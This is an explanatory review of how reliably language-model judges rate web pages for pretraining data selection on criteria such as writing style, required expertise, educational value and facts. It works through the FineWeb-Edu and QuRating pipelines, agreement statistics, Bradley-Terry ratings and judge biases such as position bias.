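# How reliably language models rate pretraining documents for writing style, required expertise and factual content

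## What a language model is asked to rate, and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It gains most of this ability in pretraining, from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus, most of which usually comes from the web. Web pages vary widely in their value as training material, from lecture notes and encyclopedia articles to shopping menus, spam and lists of keywords. Since 2023, developers have increasingly chosen training text by prompting an existing language model to rate documents for some quality, such as writing style or the expertise a reader would need. A model used this way is called a judge, and the quality it rates is called the criterion.

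Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether a page is in Finnish. But two careful readers may disagree about whether the page is beautifully written without either being mistaken. The ratings nevertheless determine what new models learn from, and there are too many for anyone to review by hand.

### From a sample of pages to a whole corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline that many later projects have followed. It starts from FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running a capable model over every page of such a corpus costs too much. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that doing so for FineWeb-Edu, which has less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens, would cost about 46 million dollars at the rates for Google's Gemini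 Flash. So the capable model, called the judge, rates only a sample, and a much cheaper model, the distilled rater, learns to reproduce those ratings and then rates the remaining pages.

1. The team drew 460,000 pages at random from one 2024 snapshot.
2. It sent each page, inside a prompt, to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The judge wrote a justification of up to 100 words and ended with a line giving a score from 0 to 5, which software could read off.
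3. A small embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. On these numbers the team trained a linear regression, in effect a weighted sum, to predict the judge's score. It used 410,000 pages for training and held back 50,000 for checking.
4. The team ran this rater over all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and rounded the outputs to whole numbers.
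5. It kept the pages that scored 3 or more. These make up FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens.

On the 50,000 pages held back, the rater reached an F1 score of 82% at the cut-off of 3. F1 combines the share of the rater's accepted pages that Llama 3 had also accepted with the share of Llama 3's accepted pages that the rater found. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama 3's scores as the truth, so the 82% measures how closely the rater copies Llama 3. It could be just as high if Llama 3 had misunderstood what makes a page educational.

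*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a similar pipeline but collected pairwise comparisons instead of scores. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose between two texts rather than giving each a number on a scale. The team gave the judge 250,000 pairs for each criterion, presented every pair in both orders, and sampled several answers each time. If four fifths of the answers favoured the second text, the judge's confidence in that text was 0.8, and the confidence margin, the gap between the two shares, was 0.6. The team then trained a distilled rater with 1.3 billion parameters to give each text a single number, so that the differences between numbers matched the confidences under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise results into scores. Rating 260 billion tokens took 520 H100 hours. The team sampled the training set at random instead of using a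 cut-off, so higher-rated documents were more likely to be included but low-rated ones still had some chance.

The design is still in use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German web pages, with 500,000 documents rated by Llama-3.3-70B for coherence and information value as well as educational quality. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) applies it to Hindi, with 320,000 documents and small classifiers in place of the judge, again because of the expense. In the German project, the judge received up to 4,096 tokens of each document but the distilled raters received at most 1,024, so on a long page the rater has to predict a score based partly on text it never receives.

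In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rates the training documents directly, without a distilled rater. The project also keeps poorly rated documents and places the judge's verdict before each text so that the model being trained can learn how the two are connected. With a distilled rater, errors can arise both where the judge departs from the criterion and where the rater departs from the judge. Direct rating removes the second kind of error but leaves the first, which is harder to detect.

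### Four criteria and an additive scale

Wettig and colleagues wanted criteria that apply to many kinds of text, depend more on content than on surface features, produce few ties and complement one another. They chose four, and the prompts for them differ only in the wording of the criterion. Each prompt shows the judge two excerpts, labelled A and B, and tells it to choose the one that fits the criterion better, disregarding language, length and order of presentation. The judge answers with one letter.

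- For writing style, the judge picks the text that "has a more polished and beautiful writing style". In the team's trials "beautiful" favoured literary writing and "polished" favoured academic writing.
- For facts and trivia, it picks the text that contains more of both, with a preference for "specific facts and obscure trivia" over common knowledge. The word "trivia" moved the judge's choices towards niche subjects and fictional worlds.
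- For educational value, the prompt gives examples of what counts: clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, questions with answers.
- For required expertise, it picks the text that "requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it".

These criteria are narrower than a general rating of quality. Required expertise measures difficulty, so a badly written patent can score higher on it than a fine essay. The prompt for facts and trivia does not mention truth, so a page of precise falsehoods would satisfy it. If "beautiful" and "polished" favor different kinds of text, changing one adjective changes what is measured. Wettig and colleagues chose their wording by trying variants on a few examples. They recommend that later work first assemble a good set of test documents and refine the prompts against it.

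Penedo and colleagues rated one criterion, educational value, and scored each page on its own. Their prompt describes five points, which the judge awards one after another:

1. The page offers some basic information on educational topics, even if advertising surrounds it.
2. The page touches on education but does not match educational standards closely. It may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material.
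3. The page suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. It is coherent, though it may be incomplete or too complex in places for grade-school pupils.
4. The page is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below, in a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter with exercises.
5. The page is outstanding for primary or grade school: easy to follow, thorough in its reasoning and free of complex or non-educational content.

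A page that earns none of these points scores 0. The team tried several formats and found that this additive scale worked best. They explain that it lets the model assess one requirement at a time and add up the points, whereas a single rating places the page in a predefined category. They tied the points to school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

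FineWeb-Edu's scale is less additive than it looks. A page that fits the description of the second point may be superficial or disorganised, but a page that earns the fourth cannot be, so the descriptions work more like successive levels than separate criteria. Writing style is part of the fourth and fifth points, and difficulty counts against a page from the third point on. "Educational value" therefore means different things in FineWeb-Edu and QuRating. A graduate text with clear, step-by-step proofs fits the QuRating prompt well but falls short of FineWeb-Edu's fourth point, so its two ratings can differ without either judge being wrong.

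Later schemes have added criteria. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses four additive scales, one of which, "professionalism", is a refined version of required expertise. DataMan has 14 criteria, and *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) labels 18 properties.

Cui and colleagues adapt the QuRating criteria to scores from 1 to 5 and have the judge give them all in one answer, along with an efficiency score and an overall score. A single score covers both the density and the accuracy of facts. In one published example, the judge gave a 3 to a geometry lesson that uses Los Angeles and California to explain the converse of a statement, describing its facts as accurate but familiar. A page with many rare facts, several of them wrong, could also get a 3. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dimensions, including expertise and fact density, may overlap,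 and that scores may be inconsistently calibrated across documents or subject areas.

### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Reliability is how far repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree, while validity is how far a rating measures the quality it is named after. A program that rated required expertise by counting words of more than twelve letters would be perfectly reliable, because it would return the same number on every run. But its validity would be poor, because it would rank the ingredients on a shampoo bottle above a terse mathematical proof.

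*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that reliability and validity place no bound on each other. This result depends on how the paper defines them, since in classical test theory random error in a rating limits how strongly the rating can correlate with anything else. Even so, a judge that gives consistent ratings may be making the same mistake each time. The paper also disputes the common assumption that agreement with a trusted set of labels shows validity. In five public data sets, rules that ignored the criterion reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. Some of a judge's agreement with people may therefore come from cues unrelated to the quality being rated.

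Researchers use the terms "reliability" and "validity" loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity as a component of reliability, whereas *Reliability without Validity* (2026) contrasts the two in its title. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses more careful terms from measurement theory. Researchers first choose a construct, the abstract thing they want to measure, and then an operation that stands in for it. Both choices involve assumptions. When a model rates web pages, the construct might be required expertise, and the operation is a prompt, a model and a rule for turning the model's answer into a number.

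A subjective criterion has no answer key for testing whether a model's ratings are valid. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe what researchers usually do instead. Several people rate each item, a rule such as majority vote merges their ratings into one "gold label", and researchers score the model by how often it agrees with those labels. This makes sense when each item has one correct rating. But when the item or the criterion is ambiguous, or when people disagree on principle, several ratings may be correct, and the gold label keeps only one of them.

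Guerdan and colleagues trace the differences between human ratings to three sources. People may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or find two answers reasonable when the form allows only one. Only lost concentration is error in the ordinary sense. The team proposes that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When it tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. Toxicity is a different criterion, but "polished and beautiful" seems to leave at least as much room for interpretation.

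Training raters reduces their disagreement but does not eliminate it. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, trained 15 people to use the FineWeb-Edu scale, which spans five points, and their scores for a few documents still differed by more than three. After rereading those documents, the team concluded that their educational value was a matter of opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the use of language-model judges on programming tasks, points out that the usual agreement coefficients assume a single correct answer. A low figure may therefore reflect either a bad judge or a question with several good answers.

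### Agreement on labels and scores

Percent agreement is the share of documents to which two raters give the same label. For numerical scores, researchers often also report within-one agreement, the share of documents on which two scores differ by at most one point. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, reports both. Within-one agreement overstates how well raters agree when they use little of the scale, since two people who choose between 1 and 2 by tossing coins will reach 100%.

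Luck can inflate exact agreement too. Suppose that two raters sort 100 documents into high and low, with this result:

| | Second rater: high | Second rater: low |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: high | 10 | 10 |
| First rater: low | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 documents, or 80%. But each of them calls only 20 documents high. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "high" with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both "low" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

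kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both raters had rated the same 40 documents high and the same 40 low, and disagreed on the other 20 with each rating 10 of them high, percent agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6.

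Correcting for chance agreement matters for web text because high scores are rare. FineWeb-Edu retains roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Two raters who each marked 9% of documents as good at random would agree on about 84% of all documents. Ali and colleagues found only 11 documents with a score of 5, the top of the scale, among the roughly 450,000 that Llama 3 had rated.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa on the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* compares exact agreement with kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks, which are sets of test questions on which judges choose between answers. Exact agreement was higher than kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark, 24.0 on another and 10.4 on the third. A report that a judge "agrees with people 80% of the time"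 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

Kappa has the opposite weakness: it can be low even when raters agree on almost every document. Suppose two raters both label the same 98 of 100 documents low and disagree on the other two, with each rater labeling one of them high. They agree on 98% of the documents, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures because, when labels are very lopsided, a low kappa may result from how kappa is calculated rather than from how the judges rated.

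Kappa can also be used without an answer key. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) computes kappa between a judge and each of three people, averages the results, and then tests whether the judge behaves like a typical human rater, rather than whether its ratings are correct. This may be the better test for writing style, although a judge could pass by having the same biases as the raters.

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 0 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of three points weighs nine times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the weighted total with the total that chance would produce:

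quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

Idahl and colleagues use this measure for their ordered labels. It suits scales on which near misses are tolerable, but a judge can score well on it while rarely giving the exact rating.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate chance, alpha pools all raters' ratings, whereas kappa uses each rater's ratings separately. This makes a trivial difference in the example with 100 documents, where alpha is 0.378. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose a distance measure that suits unordered labels, ranks or numbers. *An Empirical Study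 of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it for such reasons. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also applies it to a single judge, treating repeated runs of the same model as different raters. Alpha then measures the judge's agreement with itself, which is the narrowest sense of reliability.

### Agreement on order

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of documents, which may be all that matters to a developer who wants the best tenth of a corpus. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau takes the number of document pairs that the raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so if two raters order 40 of them alike and 5 differently, tau is 35/45, or 0.78. Both coefficients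 run from −1, for reversed orders, to 1, for identical orders. Ties call for adjusted versions, which matters on a six-point scale, where thousands of documents share each score.

Suppose now that one rater gives four documents the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same documents 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second rater is exactly one point more generous throughout. The statistics disagree about how well the two match:

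| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (distances between numbers) | 0.71 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 |

Which of these values matters depends on how the ratings are used. A developer who keeps the top half will choose the same two documents with either rater. Under FineWeb-Edu's rule, which keeps every document rated 3 or higher, the developer will keep two documents with the first rater and three with the second. Over a whole corpus, such a shift could add or remove hundreds of billions of tokens.

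Ali and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient as their main measure because they consider relative order more important than matching an arbitrary scale. They reject F1 for ordered scores because it treats an error of one point the same as an error of four, and because it drops when a judge is merely stricter or more lenient than people. *Judge's Verdict* points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with people while being systematically harsh, so its method uses correlation only as a first check and then measures kappa. Both positions are sound for their purposes, but a team that applies a fixed cut-off needs the level of the scores to be right as well as the order.

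ROC-AUC applies when one side of the comparison is a simple yes or no, for instance when people have sorted documents into good and poor and the judge has given each one a number. It is the probability that a good document, drawn at random, receives a higher number than a poor one, with ties counting half. Suppose three good documents receive 5, 4 and 2, and two poor ones receive 3 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, only the good document with a 2 and the poor one with a 3 stand in the wrong order, so the value is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph of the good documents accepted against the poor ones admitted as the cut-off moves.)

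ROC-AUC does not depend on a cut-off or on how common good documents are, so it is easier than kappa to compare between data sets. It can also mislead for the same reason. If 100 of 10,000 pages are good, a rater with an excellent ROC-AUC could have a cut-off that selects 80 of the good pages and 5% of the rest. Its selection would then contain 80 good pages and 495 poor ones.

All of these figures also depend on which documents are in the test. An error of about one point barely changes the order of pages whose true scores run from 0 to 5, but it scrambles the order of pages that all deserve a 2 or a 3. Statisticians call this range restriction, and *M-GATE* warns that it dominates agreement within a narrow band of scores, so much that such agreement can't be used to judge validity. A test set that runs from very poor to excellent pages will produce a high correlation even for a crude judge,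 although most pages on the web fall between those extremes.

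## Tests on hand-picked texts, by comparison and by score

The simplest check on a judge is to give it texts whose ranking seems obvious. In 2024 Wettig and colleagues did this for the four QuRating criteria, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. For each criterion they picked 40 web documents they considered strong and 40 they considered weak. They paired every strong document with every weak one, which made 1,600 pairs per criterion, and counted how often the judge chose the strong one.

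| Criterion | Strong documents | Weak documents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Featured Wikipedia articles, fiction, academic papers, famous speeches, Supreme Court decisions, Shakespeare | Yelp reviews, spam messages, tables and lists, Amazon reviews, spam e-mails | 97.6% |
| Facts and trivia | Wikipedia articles, lists of fun facts, trivia sections from the film site IMDb | Wikipedia summaries of Pixar films, books, poems, textbook explanations | 91.9% |
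| Educational value | Khan Academy explanations, science and history textbooks, high-level Wikipedia articles | Reality TV transcripts, fantasy and science fiction, niche Wikipedia articles, gossip news, obscure WikiHow articles | 98.2% |
| Required expertise | Wikipedia articles, technical papers, advanced textbooks, patents and laws | WikiHow and other how-to articles, children's books, nursery rhymes | 98.5% |

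The judge's choices therefore differed from the team's labels on about 38 pairs for writing style, 130 for facts and trivia, 29 for educational value and 24 for required expertise.

### Eighty documents per criterion

The 1,600 pairs for each criterion are not independent, because they reuse the same 80 documents and each document appears in 40 pairs. If the judge had placed one strong text below all 40 weak ones and made no other mistake, agreement would have been 97.5%, almost exactly the figure for writing style. The percentage doesn't show whether the 38 errors on style came from one odd document or from many. The usual margin of error for 1,600 independent trials, less than one percentage point here, would therefore be much too narrow.

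The people who wrote the prompts also chose the documents and decided which were strong, so the test measures agreement with them rather than with readers in general. According to the paper's appendix, the team did not use these documents to refine the prompts, but the caption to the list of sources gives "prompt tuning" as one of their uses. If the caption is right, the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

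A more serious problem is that the judge could have done well by recognising genres. A judge that always ranked papers, patents, textbooks and encyclopedia articles above nursery rhymes and how-to guides would get 100% on required expertise without considering how hard any particular text is. Spelling and punctuation alone would often be enough to tell Supreme Court decisions and spam apart. GPT-3.5-turbo may well have judged difficulty and style as intended, but a test built from such different genres can't show whether it did. Many of the decisions that matter in a pretraining corpus are between texts of the same genre, such as which of two restaurant reviews or two sets of lecture notes is better.

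Facts and trivia is a partial exception. Wikipedia pages make up a good part of both sets, so the judge had to tell an article full of specifics from the plot summary of a Pixar film. Agreement was lowest on this criterion. That fits the suspicion that genre helped with the other three, although the density of facts may simply be harder to judge. (Wikipedia articles stand on both sides for educational value too, but in a small share of the pairs.)

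The test does rule out a judge that applies a single idea of "good text" to every prompt. Fiction counts as strong for writing style, while books count as weak for facts and trivia, and fantasy novels as weak for educational value, so such a judge would have failed on at least one of these criteria. GPT-3.5-turbo's later choices on random pairs also show that the wording of the criterion mattered. They correlated at about 0.45 to 0.55 between most criteria, but at only 0.29 between writing style and required expertise.

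### Ten texts in order of style

Clear-cut cases do not show whether a judge can recognise differences of degree. For that, Wettig and colleagues collected ten texts and ranked them by writing style, from best to worst:

1. a passage from F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *This Side of Paradise*
2. the abstract of a paper on CRISPR gene editing
3. a featured Wikipedia article about a coal shortage in Alberta
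4. a news report by the investigative outlet Bellingcat
5. an IMDb review of *The Godfather*
6. a Yelp review of a restaurant
7. a Reddit post
8. a story that a friend of the team wrote as a child
9. several spam messages strung together
10. random letters and digits

GPT-3.5-turbo scored each text from 1 to 10 and also compared all 45 pairs. Over three runs, Kendall's tau with the team's ranking was 0.79 for the comparisons (standard deviation 0.01) and 0.61 for the scores (standard deviation 0.06).

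If there are no ties, these values mean that the comparisons put about 40 of the 45 pairs in the right order and the scores about 36. Ties are likely when a judge gives ten texts whole numbers from 1 to 10, so some of the pairs that the scores missed may have been tied rather than in the wrong order.

QuRating's main evidence for using comparisons is thus a difference of about four pairs out of 45. Moving a single text four places in the ranking would make as large a difference. The standard deviations reflect how much the judge's answers varied on these ten texts, and another ten could give a different gap. Many of the pairs are also very easy, since 17 of them include the spam or the random characters. If the judge got all of those right by both methods, it ordered about 23 of the other 28 correctly by comparison and 19 by score. The order of some of those 28 is a matter of taste, such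 as whether the CRISPR abstract is better written than the Wikipedia article.

Wettig and colleagues call this a case study, and they had other reasons to expect the result. Research in psychology and education suggests that people agree more with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, when they compare two essays than when they grade one. A person can also check a comparison more easily than a grade, because it is hard to say whether a text deserves a 6 or a 7. The team added that the gap between the two methods would vary with the model and the prompt.

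### From comparisons to ratings

A comparison produces a winner, but selecting data from a corpus requires a number for each document. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one. It assumes that every text has a hidden strength *w*, a positive number, and that two texts win against each other in proportion to their strengths:

probability that B beats A = *w*<sub>B</sub> / (*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)

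If we write each strength as *e*<sup>*s*</sup> and divide the top and bottom by *e*<sup>*s*<sub>B</sub></sup>, this becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>) = sigmoid(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)

The number *s* is the text's rating. The probability *p* is one half when the ratings are equal and approaches 1 as B's rating rises further above A's. Solving for the difference in ratings gives *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

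Suppose that 80% of the judge's answers favour B over A. Then B's rating is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 above A's. If 80% also favour C over B, C is rated another 1.39 higher, or 2.77 above A. The model then predicts that C would beat A with a probability of 94%, even though the judge never compared those two. The probabilities depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 5 to every rating leaves them unchanged. A rating of 1.2 therefore has no meaning of its own, unlike a 3 on the FineWeb-Edu scale, which corresponds to a written description.

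Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the ratings have to be a best fit. QuRating's distilled rater is trained with a penalty on each pair that is smallest when its predicted probability equals the judge's confidence. The team drew its 250,000 pairs from 500,000 documents, so a typical document took part in only one comparison. That is too little to estimate each document's strength separately, since nothing would connect one pair to another. But the rater calculates *s* from the words of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar texts.

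Without such a rater, each document needs several comparisons. Cui and colleagues use seven per document for carefully curated collections, where single scores bunch together. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and divide the ratings into five levels at fixed percentiles. Counting wins can work nearly as well. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two methods gave almost identical results when the judge compared every pair, while Bradley-Terry was slightly but consistently better when the judge compared only some pairs.

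The model also assumes that the texts can be ranked in a single order. If a judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, no set of ratings can reproduce all three choices. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found such circular preferences in comparisons of chatbot answers, in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

### Position bias

A judge may prefer a text because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. GPT-3.5-turbo showed this bias despite being instructed to ignore the order of the texts, so QuRating averages its answers from both orders.

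Suppose text A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Its average is 60% and B's is 40%, so the confidence margin is 20%. Position moved A's win rate 20 percentage points above or below its average, which is as much as the margin. QuRating trained its rater only on pairs with a margin of at least 50%, so one text had to win at least 75% of the time on average. This rule would exclude the example pair, as well as any pair on which the judge always chose the first text, because both texts would then average 50%.

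Averaging cancels the bias if it is equally strong in both orders, but it cannot recover a preference that the bias has overridden, so the team also needed the cut. Of the 245,657 pairs for which the team obtained answers, 72% passed the cut for writing style, 67% for facts and trivia, 71% for educational value and 75% for required expertise, with large differences between types of text. The distilled rater reproduced 93.5% to 95.1% of the judge's choices on held-out pairs, depending on the criterion. But those pairs had passed the same cut, so the figures exclude the quarter to a third of pairs on which the judge was least certain.

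The bias was worse when both documents were long, and GPT-3.5-turbo then tended to choose by position alone. The team therefore compared excerpts of at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and told the judge to infer the missing context. An excerpt of that length probably gives a fair impression of writing style, but it is a weaker basis for judging educational value or required expertise, since a difficult article may begin with an easy introduction.

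The team also found that the judge did worse when one prompt asked about all four criteria, so it used a separate prompt for each. A short, generic instruction describing the model as a helpful assistant worked better than one calling it an expert in every subject. These are observations from exploratory work with one model, not measured results. Later projects have not always followed them. Cui and colleagues, for example, ask a newer model for all its scores in one answer.

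### The same design with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini

*MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave QuRating's prompt for educational value to GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one QuRating used. GPT-4o compared 300,000 pairs of English texts repeatedly and in both orders, at a cost of $9,740. MuRating does not cover writing style, required expertise, or facts and trivia.

GPT-4o's comparisons were only one of four sources of judgements used to train MuRating's final rater. The others were FineWeb-Edu's distilled rater, a text classifier from the DataComp-LM project (DCLM), and AskLLM, a method that prompts a model to say whether a text would be useful for training. These three score one text at a time, so the team took the higher-scoring text in each pair as that rater's choice and discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. The team then used the share of raters that favoured a text as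 the confidence in it. MuRating also adopted the 50% cut, which excludes even splits because their margin is zero. Because the final rater learned from all four sources, its success in training runs cannot be credited to GPT-4o's comparisons alone.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods directly in a smaller experiment. They translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and 200 into Spanish. GPT-4o then judged the translations both by comparison and by scores from 1 to 10, averaging 20 answers each time. Since the content was the same, a consistent judge should have given nearly the same result in each language. The comparison results were close to this, but scores from about 3 to 6 varied considerably between languages. Scores nearer either end of the scale were steadier.

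The difference may arise because translation makes every text sound a little stiffer, which could lower each score without changing the order of two translated texts. The experiment may still overstate how consistent comparisons are, because a pair with an obvious winner yields a confidence near 0 or 1 in any language. It also doesn't test whether the judgments are correct, since it measures only their consistency.

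The most recent successor is *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026). Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also compares excerpts of up to 512 tokens in both orders, but the team uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B" instead of asking for 20 answers. In a trial on 500 samples, these probabilities differed from the shares found by repeated sampling by less than 0.03 on average, and getting them took one twentieth of the calls.

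Edu-QuRating's six criteria include factual accuracy, which QuRating's prompt for facts and trivia does not mention, and educational level, which is close to required expertise. The better of its two distilled raters reproduced 91.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices on held-out pairs, averaged over the criteria. As with QuRating, this measures agreement with the judge, not with people. Garrod and colleagues also ran the rater on about 15,800 teaching materials already tagged by level of education, and its ratings for educational level had a correlation of 0.62 with the tags. This test is looser than QuRating's test on 1,600 pairs, but the materials weren't hand-picked as extremes, so the lower figure may be more informative.

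The factual accuracy ratings for preschool materials formed two separate clusters. Garrod and colleagues suggest that fairy tales and other fantasy may be responsible. A rater that gives a story about dragons a low mark for accuracy is in a sense following the criterion, but a developer who filtered by that mark would remove fiction along with errors.

Position bias seems to be weaker in GPT-4.1-mini than in some older models, though the evidence is thin. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. The first answer won the majority on 21 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, more than chance would easily explain, and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, which could be luck. Averaged over both judges, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers that were close in quality, so random web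 pages should produce fewer reversals. For these close pairs, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

### Whether comparison still beats scoring

Studies with newer models confirm that comparison works better than a plain score, but the advantage largely disappears when the score uses the judge's probabilities. None of these studies repeats QuRating's test on web pages, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

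*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an August 2025 version of GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that had reference scores. The judge either scored each answer from 0 to 100 or compared the two directly.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference where there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
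| Agreement when each tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the gap comes from ties. GPT-5 could give any of 101 scores but used only about 20, so it often scored both answers the same. On 3,662 tied pairs for which the reference favoured one answer, direct comparison almost always produced a winner, and it picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. The judge could evidently tell the answers apart, but its scores did not reflect the difference. The sample includes 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the overall figures. In a stricter test with four answers, comparison helped in some versions but not all.

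Tied scores do no harm when a developer keeps every document above a fixed score, but they are a problem when the developer wants exactly the best 5% of a corpus and 9% of the documents have one of the top two scores. A distilled rater reduces the problem because its raw output is a decimal number, even if it was trained on whole-number scores.

The judge's own probabilities can also give finer scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a plain score keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives one text a 6 with a probability of 0.5, a 7 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.2, and another text a 6 with a probability of 0.9 and a 5 with 0.1. Both get a plain score of 6, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 6.7 for the first text and 5.9 for the second. Wettig and colleagues had no access to GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities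 at the time, and their ten-text test used plain scores.

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues tested this kind of weighted score against pairwise comparison. Their task is closer to rating web documents than the tasks in the chatbot studies are, because the judge assesses separate texts for a named quality. They used three sets of political texts: survey answers judged for fear about immigration, campaign advertisements judged for how harshly they attack opponents, and statements by members of Congress judged for grandstanding. Human raters had compared pairs of these texts, and the team used the Bradley-Terry model to turn their choices into reference ratings.

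Plain scores from 1 to 9 did worst. The judges used a few favourite numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons were better, but weighted scores generally equalled or beat them once the prompt included five examples. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings for Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the two largest judges:

| Texts | Comparisons | Weighted scores |
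|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o gave comparable results. Scoring was also cheaper, since it needs only one call per text. Weighting helps less when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B often did. Its weighted scores ordered the texts well but still clustered around a few values, which would matter when applying a cut-off.

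People rate these qualities more reliably by comparison, but the models showed no such benefit once Licht and colleagues took the models' probabilities into account. This weakens the argument from human psychology for using comparisons. QuRating's choice to use them was reasonable for GPT-3.5-turbo in 2024, but a developer who can read a current judge's probabilities has less reason to do the same.

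### Which method irrelevant features sway more

Comparison also has a weakness that the ten-text test could not reveal. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), Jeong, Park and colleagues found that judges favoured long-winded answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when comparing two answers than when assessing each one alone. Tripathi and colleagues later measured the effect with four judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge chose, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewriting model was instructed to keep the facts unchanged. They then had the judge choose again.

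The rewritten answer overturned the result in about 35% of cases under comparison and 9% under scoring. Position bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team averaged the results from both orders. Larger judges did no better, with a rate under comparison of 37.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 32.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The study left out OpenAI's models, partly because of their strong position bias, so it does not cover the judges in QuRating, MuRating or Edu-QuRating.

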